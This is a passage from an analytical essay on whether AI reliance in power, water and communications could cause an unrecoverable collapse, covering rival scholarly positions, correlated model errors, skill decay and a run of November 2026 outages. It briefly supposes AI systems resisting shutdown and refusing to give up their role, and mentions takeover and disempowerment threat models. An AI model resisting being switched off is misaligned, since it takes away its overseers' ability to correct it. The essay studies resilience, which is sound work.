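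### What the other positions accept

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two types of AI existential risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover by a very powerful AI with a gradual build-up of smaller harms. AI-assisted manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption could each weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The trigger need not be an AI failure, and a healthier society might survive it. In the toy model of repair, this build-up would be like a rising breakdown rate, which lets a smaller disaster trap the system.

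Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if infrastructure kept working. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over most of that work, officials and managers would have less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have less power to make them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegating work isn't enough to cause this, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

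The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject most of the chain in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked, and expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Companies can also limit what an AI system may do, monitor it and build in fail-safes, as they do with other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor do take one premise seriously, warning that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, because a weakness in one model would affect every product built on it.

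Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions. The two sides later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they agreed that AI should not control critical systems. So they partly disagree about whether people will follow that advice.

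In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and became exposed to cyber threats that they still struggle with. They expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course".

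Pendleton and colleagues use "reverse course" to mean removing AI from infrastructure or fixing its problems, rather than recovering from a collapse. They worry that these changes will become difficult and prohibitively expensive. That would be a loss of restart capacity, and it would come long before any unrecoverable collapse.

| Premise | Christiano | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor | Pendleton and colleagues |
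|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared AI | Wide automation is enough | Not required | Wide automation is enough | A danger to avoid | Reliance is growing |
| 2. Joint failure | Yes | Any large trigger | Not required | Safeguards should prevent it | A risk to prepare for |
| 3. Outlasts buffers | Implied | Implied | Not required | Not expected | No claim |
| 4. Restart needs AI or lost skill | Yes | Society is less resilient | People can't take back control | Avoidable | Becoming more likely |
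| 5. No outside help | Implied | Implied | Not required | Not expected | No claim |
| 6. Never returns | Yes | Yes | Yes, for human influence | Speculative | No claim |

The fourth row is the only one that bears on every position in the dispute. Christiano expects people to lose the ability to manage without AI, Pendleton and colleagues think it is starting to happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent it with ordinary engineering and regulation.

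### Can different AI systems fail together?

Using several companies' models should make a joint failure less likely, but the models may share dependencies that their customers don't know about. On 3 September 2026, several leading chatbots had problems at once. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. 9to5Google reported that Google never confirmed a Gemini outage, and that the other three all used Microsoft's Azure cloud, which was also receiving more complaints than usual. Cursor, a coding tool that relied on Claude and Grok, failed with them.

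If Azure was the cause, a company that had paid for a second chatbot as a backup could have lost both, even if the two models had no flaw in common, because they ran on some of the same computers. But Azure was only suspected, and a company using Gemini might not have noticed any disruption.

Models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33 percent on a question with three wrong options. This supports the idea that one unusual situation could mislead many models. It is much weaker evidence about power grids, because a grid operator, unlike a multiple-choice test, can reject an answer that breaks a physical limit.

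### When switching off is the outage

AI safety researchers usually use "shutdown problem" to mean the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being turned off. Infrastructure has a version of this problem even when the AI is perfectly obedient, because if a city's pumps can't run without the AI, switching off the AI cuts off the water.

This changes how much evidence people will want before they act. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is about to do serious harm, *H* the harm if they leave it running, and *L* the loss from switching it off. Switching off does less expected harm when *pH* > *L*, or

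*p* > *L* / *H*.

Suppose *H* is $1 billion. If an outage would cost $10 million, a 1 percent suspicion is enough. If the company has become so dependent that an outage would cost $600 million, its managers would need to be at least 60 percent sure. By the time they had that much evidence, some of the harm might already have happened.

Buffers and manual skills keep *L* small. Suppose a water company's tanks hold two days' supply. If its staff can take over by hand within six hours, they can switch off a suspicious AI system without any customer losing water. If the company no longer employs anyone who can run the pumps and needs 10 days to find and train people, switching off the same system leaves customers without water for eight days.

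Some services can also be stopped safely. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States because it couldn't trust its communications network. The halt was expensive and stranded many passengers, but planes on the ground are safe. Cutting off a hospital's electricity or a city's drinking water is itself harmful. AI that schedules flights may therefore be easier to switch off than AI that balances a grid, even if the airline depends on it just as heavily.

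In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared a heavily automated world to one that had delegated its work to 100 billion new employees. People would find it hard to take the work back because they would have no other way to get it done and because the AI systems could stop them. The first reason already applies to a small company that has forgotten how to do its own accounts, but the second applies only if AI systems become powerful and unwilling to give up their role.

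Operators can make a shutdown less drastic by turning the AI off one district at a time, or by keeping a simpler program ready to take over. Both measures cost money every year and seem wasteful as long as the AI works. A company that stops maintaining its old program might discover during a failure that the program no longer works with the new equipment.

### Skills that people stop practising

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with leaving a human operator to step in when automation can't cope. The operator gets little practice but has to take over in unusual and difficult situations. More reliable automation makes this worse, because the operator practises even less.

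Aviation provides some of the best evidence about which skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and noticing failed instruments.

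If the same is true of grid engineers, they may remember how to close a circuit breaker long after they are out of practice at deciding which one to close next. A black start, which restarts a grid after a total shutdown, depends heavily on those decisions because operators have to match generators with customers in small steps. The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 had an easier task in this respect, since most of the country's grid was still running.

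People may also lose skill quickly when they work with modern AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without the AI found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain some of the drop. Even after the drop, doctors found growths at nearly four-fifths of the earlier rate.

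Kalache (2025) warned in a conference talk, *From Vibes to Outages*, that software developers are becoming less familiar with their own code as AI writes more of it. Kalache works for Rootly, which sells tools for managing outages, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the worry is plausible, because someone who wrote a program usually has a better idea of where to look when it breaks.

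All this supports a weak form of the fourth premise, that repairs would take longer, but doesn't show that people would be unable to make them. Skills can come back with practice, manuals survive, and retired engineers can return to work. For a collapse, relearning would have to take longer than the food and water lasted. AI can also shorten repairs by finding faults that people miss, if it is still running. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI also depends on infrastructure, since it needs power, water, data centres and communications. A repair assistant in a distant data centre could therefore become unavailable in the blackout it was meant to help with, but a copy on the power company's own computers, with its own generator, might keep working.

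### A week of outages in November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, enough well-known systems failed to make people wonder whether something like the first two premises had come true. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The US government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or deliberate.

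| What failed | How long | What restored it | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 email and office services | Almost 24 hours | Engineers wrote a new update | None, according to Microsoft |
| FAA communications and radar links | Flights stopped for over four hours | Staff disabled two sources of excess messages | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase transactions | Less than a day | The bank dealt with a software bug | None reported |
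| Apple and Marriott online services | Temporary | Not explained publicly | None reported |
| The NSA's internal classified network | Three days of disruption | Staff brought systems back and staggered logins | Indirect, through security patches |

The Microsoft failure is the most useful test of the fourth premise. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the outage's main effects from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, though access varied by region. The Associated Press dates the outage to 11 November. A bug in a July update caused it (Constantin 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The bug made parts of a program wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on machines with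 fewer cores.

According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions triggered the bug. Maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the servers that handled email, and North American traffic was at its peak. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next one, which also failed. The outage reached its worst point within two hours, with more than 80 percent of the servers unresponsive.

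Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they came back, much like the AWS overloads described earlier. The automated recovery system was not designed for such a broad failure, and Microsoft's usual method of undoing a recent change didn't help because the change was several months old. Constantin reports that engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour. The automatic tools failed, but people who could work out the problem were still available, and they had electricity, computers and time.

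The FAA's ground stop began with a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians failed to install it in October, then returned on 13 November and forced the installation through despite a flawed fibre-optic line. The router set off a flood of messages that made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Staff traced the flood to two sources and disabled both, according to Technopolis News' *Routine fiber upgrade blamed for nationwide US flight ground stop* (2026). Restoring normal service took much longer than the repair, and more than 8,200 flights were cancelled that day.

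The JPMorgan Chase outage shows how a failure can look wider than it is. Customers of several American banks complained of delays, but Veiga (2026), in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*, reports that the other banks' services had no faults and that only their payments involving JPMorgan Chase slowed. Processing was normal again by that evening, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026).

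### AI's part in the November outages

The clearest link to AI is an indirect one at the NSA. In October, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and organizations hurried to patch it. The director of national intelligence, quoted in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), said some of the NSA's systems didn't restart properly after patching. The Associated Press reports that AI helped find the PHP flaws. Writing during the outage, Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, said it was unknown whether AI or people had found the one involved. If AI did find it, AI contributed by creating urgent maintenance work, some of which went wrong.

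The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, blames it more directly. On 13 November, he predicted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to have caused the Microsoft outage. Four days later, in *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026), he called AI partly responsible for the wider run of failures and attacks. He named three routes: inexperienced people using AI to write vulnerable code, AI agents acting carelessly on the internet, and criminals or governments using AI for attacks. He acknowledged that nobody really knew how much was due to malice and how much to incompetence.

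No public evidence so far ties any of the outages in the table to those three routes. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". That makes a rogue agent unlikely, but it may not rule out that an engineer used AI to write part of the July update. The FAA's explanation involves a router, a bad line and a technician who kept going. The NSA case has the best-supported connection to AI, but it involves defenders patching a flaw, a route that isn't on Marcus's list.

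Evidence from other companies is also disputed. Marcus's *Remember how I warned you a year ago* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon held an engineering meeting after AI-related outages. PYMNTS's *Outage news and trends* reports that in February 2026 AWS denied that an AI coding tool had caused an outage, which may not be one of those in the Financial Times report.

Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on faulty AI code. They blame technical debt, the shortcuts and missing documentation that companies leave in their software to save time. They argue that companies pursuing AI-driven productivity have cut staff, neglected old systems and lost the unwritten knowledge of how those systems work. The developer Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, similarly calls AI both a cause and a symptom.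 These accounts fit the fourth premise better than Marcus's does, because they concern people's ability to understand and repair what they run. But neither shows that layoffs or lost knowledge delayed a repair in November, and a well-staffed company could also have missed an old bug in testing.

Judged against the six premises, the week's outages give little support to the argument for collapse. They had different immediate causes, so they don't show that one cause can stop many sectors together. A cluster can also arise by chance. If large outages struck at random, at an invented average rate of one every two weeks, the chance of four or more in a given week would be about 1 in 570, and the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 9 percent. The cluster may also partly reflect news coverage, since reporters were probably more willing to cover a sign-in fault at Marriott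 after planes had stopped flying. None of the outages lasted long enough to threaten food or water supplies. Repair crews could get help from elsewhere, and the services came back.

The week can't show that the premises will stay false, though, because the software that failed was mostly conventional and people still knew how to fix it. It does show that an automatic recovery system can fail in the sort of broad outage where people need it most, which is a reason to keep engineers who can work without one.

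### Breadth, permanence, repair or a lower threshold

Any of four thresholds could matter most in this dispute. One is breadth, because shared models could spread a failure across sectors that used to fail separately, which would make AI different from a bad transformer or a broken pump. But breadth alone doesn't bring a society close to collapse, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

Governments could get better evidence of how broad a failure could be by recording which models, cloud providers and software suppliers each critical service relies on, and what the service does when they are unavailable. If the records showed many independent systems with working alternatives, there would be less reason to share Christiano's fear. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary safeguards would be harder to defend if the records showed that a single model or cloud region could stop power, payments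 and water in dozens of countries.

Irreversibility is the right threshold for a claim about existential risk, and it is where Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. differ most from the people who study outages. But it is a poor basis for agreement about infrastructure, because nobody can test in advance whether a future society would rebuild.

People can still observe smaller reversals. If companies and governments regularly withdrew AI from tasks it had performed badly, and employees took the work back, a permanent loss of control would seem less likely. If these institutions repeatedly failed to withdraw AI even when voters or managers wanted it withdrawn, that outcome would seem more likely. Neither pattern would prove much about the distant future, but either would be better evidence than another hypothetical scenario.

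Much of the policy debate requires only a lower threshold. Suppose an AI failure has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a regional outage that costs $1.1 billion, for an expected loss of $11 million a year. A team of manual operators who could halve the damage would be worth up to $5.5 million a year, even to someone who thinks collapse is impossible. So Pendleton and colleagues can recommend stronger safeguards now without claiming that civilization is at risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor can support resilience too. The case for safeguards depends on the frequency and cost of ordinary failures, so incident reports and insurance claims could strengthen or weaken it.

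The lower threshold can't justify every measure, however. Keeping manual operators costs little compared with banning AI from a whole sector, and a ban would also allow any accidents the AI would have prevented. Someone who wants a ban because AI could cause collapse still has to defend the premises behind that claim.

Restart capacity is the best candidate for the threshold that determines whether an AI failure could cause a collapse. Without it or outside help, even a fairly simple software fault could start one. It is also the threshold on which the two sides make different predictions that people can check before a catastrophe.

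The most direct check is a drill in which a utility switches off its AI and runs by hand. Staff would measure how long they took to restore each essential function and compare that with how long the stored water, fuel or food would last. It would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view if drills usually succeeded, even years after the utility had adopted AI. The fourth premise would look much stronger if performance kept getting worse as experienced staff retired, despite extra training.

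Such drills need to be harder than those a single company would normally run. A water company that practises while its phones, suppliers and cloud services are all working hasn't tested a joint failure. Several sectors would have to practise together, without the AI tools and networks they share, and continue until the first backup generators need more fuel. Operators could rehearse part of this on simulators or in one small district, since a full test might cause the outage they are preparing for.
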